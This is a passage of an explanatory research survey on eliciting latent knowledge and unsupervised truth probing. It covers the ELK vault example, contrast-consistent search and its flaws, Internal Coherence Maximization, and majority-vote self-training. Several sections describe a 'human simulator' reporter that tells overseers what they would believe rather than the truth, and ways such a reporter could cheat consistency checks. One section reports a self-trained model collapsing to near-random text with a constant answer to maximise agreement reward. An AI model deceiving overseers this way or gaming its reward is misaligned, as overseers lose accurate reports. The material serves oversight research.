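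The predictor must account for the tampering to predict that footage. Christiano and colleagues want to train a reporter, an extra part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply training answers only for scenes they understand, such as those where a weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious.

Two different reporters fit those answers. The direct translator infers the diamond's location from the predictor's state, while the human simulator infers what a person who saw the predicted footage would believe.

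| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage | Diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only when the footage is faked, and the people who label the training data would mislabel that case. Both reporters have the same training loss on everything those people label correctly, so nothing in the data favours the honest one.

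### Why human belief is a harder rival than a scrambled code

Many wrong readings of a concept are arbitrary, like the model's reading of a 2 as a 4. More tasks or a few labelled examples usually expose them. Christiano and colleagues don't worry about a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it answers "banana", because they expect ordinary training methods to avoid such odd rules.

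The human simulator, by contrast, follows a sensible rule, and its answers are about as consistent as a person's beliefs. More human labels won't expose it, because it predicts exactly what a human labeller would write. If the labellers make mistakes, it fits the data better than the direct translator. It may also be simpler. If the predictor represents the world in an unfamiliar way, translating its state into human terms could take a very complicated function, while the complexity of simulating a person stays the same.

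The human simulator also fails where errors are most dangerous. It is wrong only about plans that fool people, whereas an arbitrary misreading would cause errors on all sorts of plans. The vault's AI searches for plans that look good to people, so its search could lead straight to the plans that fool them.

Better labels help up to a point. One person could run the vault, try to fool the others, and then label the scenes truthfully. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits flaw 9 while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulated the observer would get this scene wrong. But a reporter could instead simulate a more careful person who checks all 100 flaws. It would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no person knows. AI assistants could teach people more, but Christiano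 and colleagues think the vault's AI might still learn things that the assistants could not explain with reasonable resources.

This reasoning is deliberately pessimistic. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe a plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely that case is. They find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would go on to answer hard ones honestly, but they argue that nobody has shown that it would.

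### Consistency as a remedy

One proposed remedy is to compare the reporter's answers across many scenes. The human simulator treats each scene separately, so its answers might be inconsistent. For example, it might report tampering in one scene and no tampering in an almost identical scene where the evidence is out of view.

Some inconsistencies would show up only in the statistics. Suppose that repeatedly reading one location in the computer's memory looks harmless but has a 49% chance of corrupting the camera, while the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the thief. The diamond will then look safe about half the time, nearly always because of tampering. A person who doesn't know about the memory trick thinks the chance of tampering is also 1%, so when the diamond looks safe, they consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely.

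The human simulator would therefore give each event an overall probability of about 25%, but would hardly ever report both. If the events were independent, they would happen together about 6% of the time. The direct translator would report a 49% chance of tampering, a 1% chance of a successful defence, and no connection between them. An overseer could penalise the human simulator for its strange correlation without understanding the memory trick.

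But a bad reporter could learn to pass this check too, by simulating the person and then adjusting its answers to remove the correlation. Christiano and colleagues suspect that every such check can be cheated somehow, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. Training that favours fast reporters might still produce the honest one if cheating takes more computation than honest translation. They say their argument against this remedy is far from conclusive.

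Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another way a reporter could cheat, under a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the footage. Its answers then vary and are consistent with the world it picked, but they don't depend on where the diamond actually is.

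Christiano and colleagues were most interested in the idea of looking at why a reporter's answers are consistent. The direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's own representation of events is, while the human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that explains the footage. Telling the two apart would require a way to trace these reasons inside the computation, and the researchers admit that their idea of a "reason" is vague.

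### Feedback from people with false beliefs

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, take the human's mistaken beliefs as given and try to correct for them. They cite an early experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the judges gave positive feedback because they thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it. With a record of what the judges believed, the training system could have attributed that feedback to grasping instead of hovering.

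Their model describes a course of events ξ by its features ω, such as "diamond in the room". Let λ(ξ, ω) be how strongly the feature is present, and R(ω) how much the person values it. The true value of the events is

G(ξ) = Σ_ω λ(ξ, ω) × R(ω)

The person sees only an observation o, such as a video, and believes that each feature is present to the degree ε(o, ω). The feedback is therefore

F(o) = Σ_ω ε(o, ω) × R(ω)

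The task is to recover G from F. Suppose one feature in the vault example is "footage tampered with" and the person never suspects tampering. Then ε is zero for that feature in every video, and the feedback is the same whether the person would hate tampering or love it. Lang and Forré call this leftover freedom the ambiguity, and it closely resembles the set of remappings that a driving rule leaves open. Showing the person one video with obvious tampering could remove the ambiguity. In general, it disappears if the true features of every possible course of events are a weighted sum of the beliefs that the person forms about some set of observations.

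So feedback about obvious tampering can, in theory, show how much people would object to hidden tampering. But applying that value to a new plan requires λ, which includes whether tampering really happened, the very fact the vault's reporter was supposed to determine. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can write down a person's features and beliefs exactly. They propose approximating them with the internal representations of foundation models, which requires those representations to contain the relevant human concepts in a usable form.

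### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for one such concept, truth, without using labels. They reasoned that truth follows logical rules that few other features in a language model are likely to follow. In particular, a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts from yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and turns each into two texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". The researchers run the language model on each text and record its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the method doesn't just detect which word comes last.

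Next, they train a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

Here φ(x) is the adjusted list of activations, θ is a list of weights, b is a single number, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The value p(x) is meant to be the probability that the text x is true. Training changes only θ and b, not the language model.

For each question, the probe's loss is the sum of two terms:

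L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would also make it zero, so the confidence term pushes the smaller probability towards zero. For example, if the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, for a total loss of 0.05. If it gives both 0.5, the total is 0.25. Training minimises the average loss over all the questions.

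To answer a question, the method averages the two estimates of "yes":

½ [p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)]

In the example this is 0.85, and any result above 0.5 counts as "yes".

The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", because a perfect probe would still have zero loss if it reversed all its answers. Burns and colleagues tried both readings and counted the more accurate one. They also point out that conjunctions could identify the right reading without labels. A true claim joined to a false one with "and" makes a false claim, so whichever group the probe puts the combined claim in should be the false one.

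They tested six language models on ten sets of questions, including film reviews, news topics and common sense. The table gives the average accuracy for five of the models, because the sixth had trained on most of the test sets. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Method | Uses correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model, with its bias towards one answer removed | No | 67.2% |
| Contrast-consistent search | No | 71.2% |
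| Split the questions along the main direction of variation | No | 70.1% |
| Train a probe on correct answers | Yes | 83.7% |

The probe was slightly more accurate than asking the model directly, but much less accurate than a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tested whether it worked when a model's output was wrong, by starting the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of one model's direct answers, UnifiedQA's, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

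This result is encouraging but weak. The prefix hardly affected most of the models, and a prefix with correct answers had similar effects, so UnifiedQA may only have had trouble with an unusual prompt. Burns and colleagues did not test any model that was actively deceiving someone.

### Any yes-or-no feature will fit

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the two loss terms cannot distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no feature of the questions. The proof takes only a few lines. Choose any feature h that equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. It could be 1 whenever the question has an even number of words. Now consider a probe with

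p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h

Its consistency term is

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

Its confidence term is

min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. Its final answer is

½ [h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h

The probe has the lowest possible loss, but all its answers depend on the number of words in the question. "Are cats mammals?" has three words, so the probe answers "no". It assigns a probability of one to the claim that cats are not mammals and zero to the claim that they are, which is logically consistent.

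The negation rule does little to identify which claims are true. Given n claims and their negations, a labeling satisfies the rule if it marks exactly one of each pair as true. Each pair allows two choices, so 2ⁿ labelings satisfy the rule. For 20 claims, that is 1,048,576 labelings, only one of which is correct for every claim.

Adding logical rules reduces the number of possible labelings. Let A be "Rex is a dog" and B be "Rex is a mammal". The negation rule allows four labelings: both true, both false, only A true, and only B true. Adding "A implies B" rules out "only A true" and leaves three. Further rules could rule out more, but rules that only relate claims to one another allow every labeling that doesn't contradict itself. Under such rules, Rex could be a dog, a cat or a goldfish. Somebody has to look at Rex to find out which he is. Once they have established that he is a dog, the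 implication shows that he is also a mammal.

The proof resembles the neuro-symbolic theorem about the car that classifies pedestrians as red lights, but here the training constrains the model even less, because it doesn't include correct answers. The proof also applies directly to the human simulator, because if a person's beliefs about the vault are coherent, then "what this person believes" is a yes-or-no feature that passes every logical test.

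Farquhar and colleagues extend the result to imperfect probes. Take any probe and any feature, and find the questions on which they disagree. For those questions, replace p(x⁺) with 1 − p(x⁺), and p(x⁻) with 1 − p(x⁻). The number inside the consistency term only changes sign, so its square stays the same. The confidence term also stays the same if it treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, which requires a small correction to the original formula:

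min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}²

The new probe has exactly the same loss as the old one and gives whatever answers the chosen feature dictates.

Like the theorem about the car, this proves only that bad solutions exist. A real probe computes a single weighted sum of the activations, and it may not be able to express a feature such as the number of words. Even if it can, training may not find that solution. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which features such probes learn in practice.

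### Random words and Alice's opinion

They used three language models: Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5 (11 billion), and a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions. Besides contrast-consistent search, they tried two standard methods that look for the main pattern in the activations and ignore logical consistency. They trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points.

In one experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. On Chinchilla, all the methods did well with an ordinary prompt. Farquhar and colleagues then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the contrast-consistent probes now separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. A probe trained on correct answers still classified the reviews well, so the activations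 still contained the information about them.

The effect was weaker in some other tests. When the task was to identify the topic of a text, the two standard methods still did well on Chinchilla. The random words also affected the instruction-tuned T5 less than they affected the other models.

The researchers also tested a more realistic distraction, another person's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, then gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly at predicting the review's actual sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough for Chinchilla and the original T5, but the instruction-tuned T5 needed several for a clear effect, and the researchers used five.

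In another experiment, the prompt only implied Alice's opinion about the test question. It showed her identifying the topics of texts correctly, except that she refused to answer "company" because she disliked capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. On Chinchilla, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given about companies but did well on other topics. The standard methods mostly gave the right answer, and so did all the methods on the instruction-tuned T5.

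This experiment is the closest to the human simulator, since the probes seem to have picked up what someone would say instead of what is true. However, each text the model read ended with a sentence like "Alice says 'Choice 1'", which is probably true of Alice if choice 1 is the wrong topic for a text about a company. A probe that detected true sentences perfectly would give the same result. The prompt about film reviews has a similar problem, because it ends with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative" after explaining that everyone copies Alice.

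Farquhar and colleagues note that, in the film review experiment, the probe may only detect whether Alice's word matches the final word. So the experiments with Alice show that an opinion in the prompt can change what a probe detects, but not that the probe has found a representation of her beliefs. The result with random words is harder to explain away, since "Banana" has nothing to do with whether a review is positive.

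In all these cases, the misgrounded concept is in the probe. The language model may represent the review well, as the probe trained on correct answers suggests, while the overseer's probe labels something else as "true". In the car, by contrast, the fault was in the network that controlled the driving.

### What the model represents most strongly

The obvious reply to the theorem is that the original probes often found the truth. So many labelings fit that an average accuracy of 71% can't be luck. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews also averaged 71.8% when Burns and colleagues tested it on other tasks, so it had not just learned a quirk of the reviews.

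Something other than the loss must have favoured the truth. Burns and colleagues' results suggest that the truth was easy to find because, as they concluded, it is a salient feature in language models. Their probe sometimes did well after training on a single pair of texts, and splitting the questions along the main direction of variation, without any consistency term, was almost as accurate as the full method.

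Farquhar and colleagues largely accept this explanation but are less hopeful, because a probe that finds whatever is most prominent finds the truth only when nothing else is more prominent. Contrast-consistent search tends to make the same predictions as the method that ignores consistency, so the consistency terms add little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the texts, the word at the end, and that the method then relies on the unstated assumption that truth is the next most prominent.

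This supports Lewis's side of the dispute with Putnam, because some meanings do fit a learner better than others. Pretraining seems to have made the difference between right and wrong answers easy to find on ordinary questions. But how easy it is to find also depends on details unrelated to the truth. When Farquhar and colleagues tried questions designed to bring out common misconceptions, Chinchilla's probes did poorly. The probes did better when the prompt included instructions to take each question literally and avoid myths.

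That sensitivity might arise because the instructions made Chinchilla evaluate whether the text was true, which Burns and colleagues note is necessary for their method to work. Even if so, an overseer who couldn't check the answers would not know which prompt to trust.

Another reply is that a model may represent only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick the right one. Two well-chosen questions with known answers could be enough to pick from four candidates. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe.

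Even a short list might be hard to use if it included the overseers' own beliefs. Only questions that the overseers get wrong could separate those beliefs from the truth. To use those questions, the overseers would first have to learn the correct answers from an independent source.

### Truth probes since then

Many later probes learn from statements that people have labelled true or false. This rules out features like "Banana", which don't match the labels. In this line of research, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) follows up on the vault problem by looking for patterns in a model's activations that point to the truth even when the model's output is false.

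Recent results are mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions whether every language model represents truth along a single direction in its activations, but reports that truth probes generalise well in tests that include logical variations of the original statements and question-answering tasks.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that a probe trained on simple factual statements was almost perfect on new statements of the same type from layer 4 onwards. But in the early layers, the first stages of a model's computation, it consistently misclassified negated versions of the statements. Between layers 4 and 10, it labelled true ones as false and false ones as true. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a true statement above a false one, was close to zero on these negated statements. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled them well.

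The early probe plausibly detects whether two things are strongly associated, though the experiment doesn't establish this. Such a probe would give a high score to "Paris is in France" but not to "Paris is in Japan". It would also give a high score to "Paris is not in France", even though that is false. If this is what it detects, the early probe has a misgrounded concept of truth that agrees with the real one on every simple statement, so no number of test statements without "not" would reveal the mistake.

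Published descriptions of these methods sometimes overstate the evidence. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) credits Burns and colleagues with recovering a truth direction "by exploiting the logical consistency of statement-negation pairs". They did find a direction that often matched the truth, but the theorem and the random words suggest that consistency had little to do with it.

Labels and tests on negated statements still do not rule out that a probe tracks what informed people believe rather than what is true. When people label a statement such as "Paris is in France", the two are the same, so a probe that scores perfectly could be tracking either. Mathematics might offer a way to separate them, because Lean can sometimes prove a claim that most experts expected to be false. If a probe gave the proven answers before anyone had published them, it would be hard to argue that it was only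 tracking expert opinion. It could still be tracking what a better mathematician would believe. That would be harmless in mathematics, but it would not help in a vault where the deception relies on something that mathematician does not know.

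## Models fine-tuned on their own coherent labels

Contrast-consistent search could not single out the truth because any yes-or-no feature satisfies its rule about statements and their negations. Internal Coherence Maximization keeps a similar rule. To address this problem, Wen and colleagues add a requirement that a pretrained model be able to predict the labels from one another. Unlike a probe, their method also fine-tunes the model on the labels it finds, so if those labels follow the wrong concept, the model learns that concept.

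### How the algorithm finds its labels

The algorithm starts with a list of claims, such as "each box had 5 pencils inside", and has to label each one true or false without any correct answers. It gives a set of labels D the score

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

I(D) counts contradictions, using one simple rule for each kind of task. For factual questions and mathematics problems, two different answers to the same question contradict each other. For comparisons, "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A".

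P(D) is the mutual predictability of the labels:

P(D) = Σ_i log p(y_i | x_i, all the other claims and their labels)

Here x_i is a claim, y_i is its label, and p is the probability that the pretrained model assigns to that label when given the other labelled claims as examples. The sum is near zero when the model can confidently predict every label from the others, and very negative when the labels look arbitrary. The weight α starts at 50, and Wen and colleagues sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search was rejecting too many labels.

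There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the algorithm builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. Pick another claim, favouring unlabelled ones that the rule connects to claims with labels.
3. Give it the label that the model finds more likely in view of the current labels.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every permitted pair of labels for the two claims and keep the pair with the best score.
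5. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by d, keep the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

The last step keeps the search from getting stuck because of a few bad early labels. The algorithm can also relabel claims, and it took two to four steps per claim on average. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the finished labels.

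### How well the labels work

The experiments tested the method on four tasks. In TruthfulQA, the model judges whether an answer is true, on questions that tend to draw out common misconceptions. In GSM8K, it judges whether a solution to a school arithmetic problem is correct, including the steps. In Alpaca, it chooses which of two replies to a user is more helpful and harmless. In the last task, it reads two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and says which the man wrote.

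The table gives accuracy on new examples after fine-tuning Llama models on different labels. The last column gives the best result for contrast-consistent search, which involves no fine-tuning.

| Task | Correct labels | The algorithm's labels | GPT-4o's labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
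| Alpaca | 65.5% (one person's labels) | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | – |

Wen and colleagues thought the results were too good to be true, so they reran the experiments from a file without any labels. One of the researchers also reproduced the findings with separate code on a Claude model. Some of the questions may have been in the Llama models' pretraining data, but without examples these models often did no better than guessing.

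The blog task is the most relevant to oversight because people are bad at it. Five annotators were right 60% of the time on the test posts, and the algorithm reached 80% without their help. Training on correct labels gave almost the same result, so 80% may be the most the model can get from the text. The model may be judging which post sounds more like a man's, a concept that would usually agree with which post a man wrote but would fail for men who write about subjects unusual for men.

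Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant this way. They used a version of the algorithm for larger datasets to label 5,000 pairs of replies by which was more helpful, harmless and honest, with a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet supplying the predictions. They trained a reward model on these labels, then trained the assistant on its scores for 250,000 episodes. On average, the assistant did as well as one whose reward model was trained on Anthropic's human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety, and lower on mathematics and code.

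A third reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, produced the scores, so they show that this model rated the two assistants about equally. If it shared a misconception with the assistant, the scores would not reveal it. But when the reward models were tested directly on pairs with known preferences, the Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on human labels was more accurate on average with 5,000 training pairs. On two hard sets of pairs, it reached 66% accuracy, while most of the others were close to chance.

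### What each part of the score rules out

Wen and colleagues explain the score with two pairs of claims. The first pair is the claim that honesty is more harmless than lying and the reverse claim. The second pair compares writing correct code with hacking unit tests (getting code to pass its tests without doing its job). If each pair must contain one true and one false claim, four labellings remain.

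| "More harmless" in the first pair | "More harmless" in the second pair | Does one idea explain both? |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Correct code | Yes, harmlessness |
| Lying | Hacking the tests | Yes, harmfulness |
| Honesty | Hacking the tests | No obvious one |
| Lying | Correct code | No obvious one |

The rule permits every row. Mutual predictability counts against the last two, because the label in one pair doesn't help predict the label in the other. But the second row is predictable too, at least for a model that detects that "true" and "false" are swapped. The first row has the advantage because the model learned the word "harmless" in pretraining.

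Like the negation rule, this one permits 2ⁿ labellings for n separate comparisons, and reversing every label in one of them always gives another. A model trained on the reversed labels would choose the worse reply every time without breaking the rule. (As worded, the rule would also let both claims in a pair be false, but the worked example requires the two labels to differ.)

The rule for rival answers is stronger in one respect, because it determines which end of the scale means "true", something contrast-consistent search had to leave open. If at most one of three answers is true, the rule permits four labellings, one with no true answer and three with exactly one. Reversing any of these makes at least two answers true, which the rule forbids. The rule still doesn't determine which answer is right, and 20 such questions have 4²⁰ permitted labellings, or about 1.1 trillion.

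In practice, the rules mostly stop the algorithm from giving every claim the same label. A long run of "true" is easy to predict, so it scores well on mutual predictability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives each label in the table's first row a probability of 0.9, and each label a probability of 0.95 when all four claims are "true". With α at 50, the first row scores 50 × 4 × log 0.9, or about −21. The run of "true" labels scores 50 × 4 × log 0.95 − 4, or about −14, so the worse labelling wins despite the penalty of 4 (the formula counts each of the two contradictions twice). Wen and colleagues found that the penalty alone left many contradictions, so the search also repairs them as it goes.

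Removing the rules altogether lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately, but on Alpaca the search then almost always gave every example the same label. The paper concludes that mutual predictability accounts for most of the method's success.

Another experiment started the search on TruthfulQA with only wrong labels. Accuracy fell somewhat but did not collapse, so the search recovered instead of settling on the reversed meaning. It is hard to tell how much the pretrained model contributed to this recovery, because the rule forbids the reversed labelling on TruthfulQA anyway. The same test would have been more informative on Alpaca, where the rule permits the reversed labelling.

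### Poems about the sun

If the method's results come mostly from the pretrained model, the method should fail when that model doesn't connect the intended concept with the task. To show this, Wen and colleagues imagined a person who really likes poems about the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and counted that poem as the better one. The algorithm received the poems and an instruction to judge which was better, but no mention of the sun. Running on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, it did no better than guessing.

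The intended labels were compatible with both parts of the score, since they contain no contradictions and a rule about a single word should be easy to predict from examples. But the search starts with random labels and repeatedly chooses the label to which the model gives a high probability. Nothing in that process favors judging poems by whether they mention the sun, so the search presumably settled on labels that fit some other idea of a good poem.

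Wen and colleagues designed the task to be impossible, since no method could have guessed a private taste from unlabelled poems. A sentence about the sun in the instructions might well have made it solvable. The test matters for oversight because the failure could not have been detected from the score, which measures only how well labels fit together. Labels for the wrong concept can fit together perfectly. The researchers knew the algorithm had failed only because they had invented the preference themselves.

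An accuracy of 50% is also an unusually obvious failure. Labels based on tidiness instead of rigour, like those of the proof grader described earlier, would be much harder to catch. Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to check whether a model interprets its instructions as intended.

### When something else stands out more

In the poem test, the instructions left out the intended concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested cases where the instructions name the concept but another one stands out more. They replaced Internal Coherence Maximization with a method that takes less compute, in which a model labels a set of examples and then repeatedly relabels them using its own previous labels as a guide. Earlier work had found the two methods about equally accurate. They also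 tested contrast-consistent search and several other probes, all on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

One dataset contains public statements with two unrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political stance. When the prompt asked for political stance, every method's labels mostly matched it. When the prompt asked for factual correctness, the labels from every type of method except a group of probes that voted together still agreed more with political stance than with the facts.

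Here a model was given a word for one concept and used it to mean another, even though both had surely appeared in its pretraining data. The model was small, and a current one would probably separate truth from politics better. Unlike the car, it gave wrong answers, so anyone who could check the facts would have noticed the fault. But the case for these methods rests on tasks where nobody can check the facts.

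The results on comments from a news site were similar, with one difference that favours the method. When the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, most methods produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as they matched sexual explicitness, but the labels from the substitute for Internal Coherence Maximization matched sexual explicitness better.

The problem seems to be larger when the distraction is more prominent. Canavan and colleagues took pairs of solutions to arithmetic problems, one right and one wrong, and randomly chose one of the two to change. Adding a statement that a character agreed with that solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2.

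Confidence was of little use as a warning sign. When the researchers mixed arithmetic with political opinions that have no correct answer, every method showed about the same confidence in both.

In one case, a few correct labels helped even though they came from a different task. The goal was to rank malicious sequences of computer commands below safe ones, using training examples that were almost all safe. No method without labels performed well. A probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time on a model with 70 billion parameters, but only 67% on the smaller model.

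### A theory of why coherence works

Qiu and colleagues offer a mathematical account of both the successes and the failures. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under a model:

χ = log₂ [ p(a₁) × p(a₂ | a₁) × p(a₃ | a₁, a₂) × … ]

Each factor is the probability the model assigns to one answer given the earlier ones. Suppose the model gives the first two answers a probability of ½ each and the third a probability of 1. The coherence is then −2, so a program could use the model to compress the answers into 2 bits, and a more coherent set of answers would take fewer bits.

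Internal Coherence Maximization optimises a close relative of this quantity, in which each label depends on all the others, not just the earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues note a parallel with reflective equilibrium, the philosophical method of adjusting principles and judgements until they agree. Some philosophers worry that mutual support between beliefs is circular.

The main theorem concerns a learner with N known answers and many unlabelled questions. A learner that only tries to fit the known answers may memorise them and do badly on everything else. A standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for complexity and maximise

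accuracy on the N known answers − √[(2L + c) / 2N]

where L is the number of bits needed to store the learner's full set of answers, and c depends on how certain the guarantee must be. L depends on which model does the compressing. Qiu and colleagues prove that the best worst-case guarantee of this kind comes from the model closest to the process that generated the correct answers. They argue that this is in practice a pretrained language model, because it has learned from the largest sample of data.

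The theorem requires some known answers. With none (N = 0), the formula divides by zero, and Qiu and colleagues only conjecture about when coherence alone would lead to the same result. The theorem therefore supports a method without any labels less strongly than a summary of it might suggest.

In the theorem, accuracy means agreement with the process that generated the answers. In the poem test, that process was one person's taste, which the pretrained model approximated badly, so the failure is consistent with the theory. But a model that learned from human writing is a good approximation to people stating what they believe. On questions that people get wrong, the most coherent answers could therefore be the wrong answers people would give, which is the same problem as the vault's human simulator.

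### Rewarding the majority answer

A simpler way to train on coherence is the majority-vote reward, which scores each of a model's responses to a problem:

r(y) = 1 if response y gives the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

*TTRL* (2025) applied this reward to a test's questions without using the correct answers. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, this raised the accuracy of one mathematics model's majority answers on a set of competition problems from 66.4% to 85.2%.

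This gain is surprising because a vote contains no information about which answer is correct. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, and a model answers 9 in 40% of its attempts, 12 in 35% and 15 in 25%. Training that repeatedly rewarded the most common answer would push 9 towards 100%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single problem, the initially most likely answer takes over whether or not it is right. Taking more samples would make the result worse in this example, because 12 would sometimes win by luck in a vote over only a few attempts. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates errors due to luck from errors that occur because the model's most likely answer is wrong. More attempts remove only the errors due to luck.

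The gains come from training on many problems at once. In the experiments in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, a problem's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Most of the change came from training on the other problems, where the majority answer was usually right. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest problems in a test it had not trained on. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those, about three times as many as chance variation would explain.

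The model still improved more when trained on correct answers than on majority votes. Over the same 20 steps, the accuracy of its majority answer on the full test rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with correct answers and to 77.2% with majority votes.

Longer training can erase the gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the answers it gave most often. When trained on either of two problem sets, the model roughly doubled its accuracy on new tests and did about as well as a model trained on correct answers. On a third, harder set of 17,398 problems, it improved for 400 to 600 steps and then got worse, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving.

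Meanwhile, its reward rose sharply. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. A model that always gives one answer agrees with itself perfectly, so this strategy earns the highest possible reward. An overseer who looked only at agreement would have taken this failure for successful training.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to delay or avoid the collapse. They could stop training in time by checking accuracy on 1% of the problems, about 174, for which they needed correct answers. Training stayed stable when they kept using the original model's majority answers instead of updating them. It also stayed stable when they trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which they could pick without correct answers by choosing those with the largest majorities. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) similarly accepts a majority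 answer only when agreement is strong. In the example above, that would probably exclude the 40% vote for 9, but not a misconception that the model repeats in every attempt.

Whether the method works also depends on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained several small, old models on their own majority answers for a long time, and only the one specialised in mathematics held up. A general model of the same size got worse on science questions after a sudden jump in reward. It is unclear how far the result applies to larger models.

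### Errors that follow a rule

Randomly flipping some of the correct rewards, so that a right answer earns nothing or a wrong one earns a point, slows training down without changing its direction, as *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* found. If ε is the share of flipped rewards, the average update to the model becomes

(1 − 2ε) × the correct update

With 20% of the rewards flipped, the model moves only 60% as far.

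The result was very different when a rule flipped the rewards for the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones, which in effect favoured short responses. At the same error rate of about 20%, the similarity between the corrupted update and the correct one fell to 0.29, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. At about 31% it was −0.13, so on average the model would have moved slightly away from correct answers.

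Response length is an artificial rule, but a grader that mistook tidiness for rigour would go wrong in a similar way. It would reward tidy bad proofs and penalise untidy good ones, so its errors would add up across thousands of proofs. Knowing that 80% of the grades were right would not tell an overseer whether training on them would help.

Wen and colleagues found an apparently opposite result, in which their algorithm's labels worked better than correct labels with the same number of random errors added. They suspect their labels worked better because they fit the model's own understanding of the task. The two results are probably compatible, because the model's understanding was mostly right in those tasks and the labels served as examples in a prompt. Random errors in a prompt can confuse the model, and they can't average out over many updates.

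### Incoherence as a sign of error

Coherence is more useful for testing a model that nobody has trained to be coherent. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on a basic law of probability:

P(X) = Σ_z P(z) × P(X | z)

In one problem, X is the closure of a textile plant, and z is whether a newspaper that reported on it is careful or careless. The newspaper has a 25.8% chance of being careful. The chance of closure is 11.4% if it is careful and 37.4% if it is careless. The overall chance of closure must then be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation, so a model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

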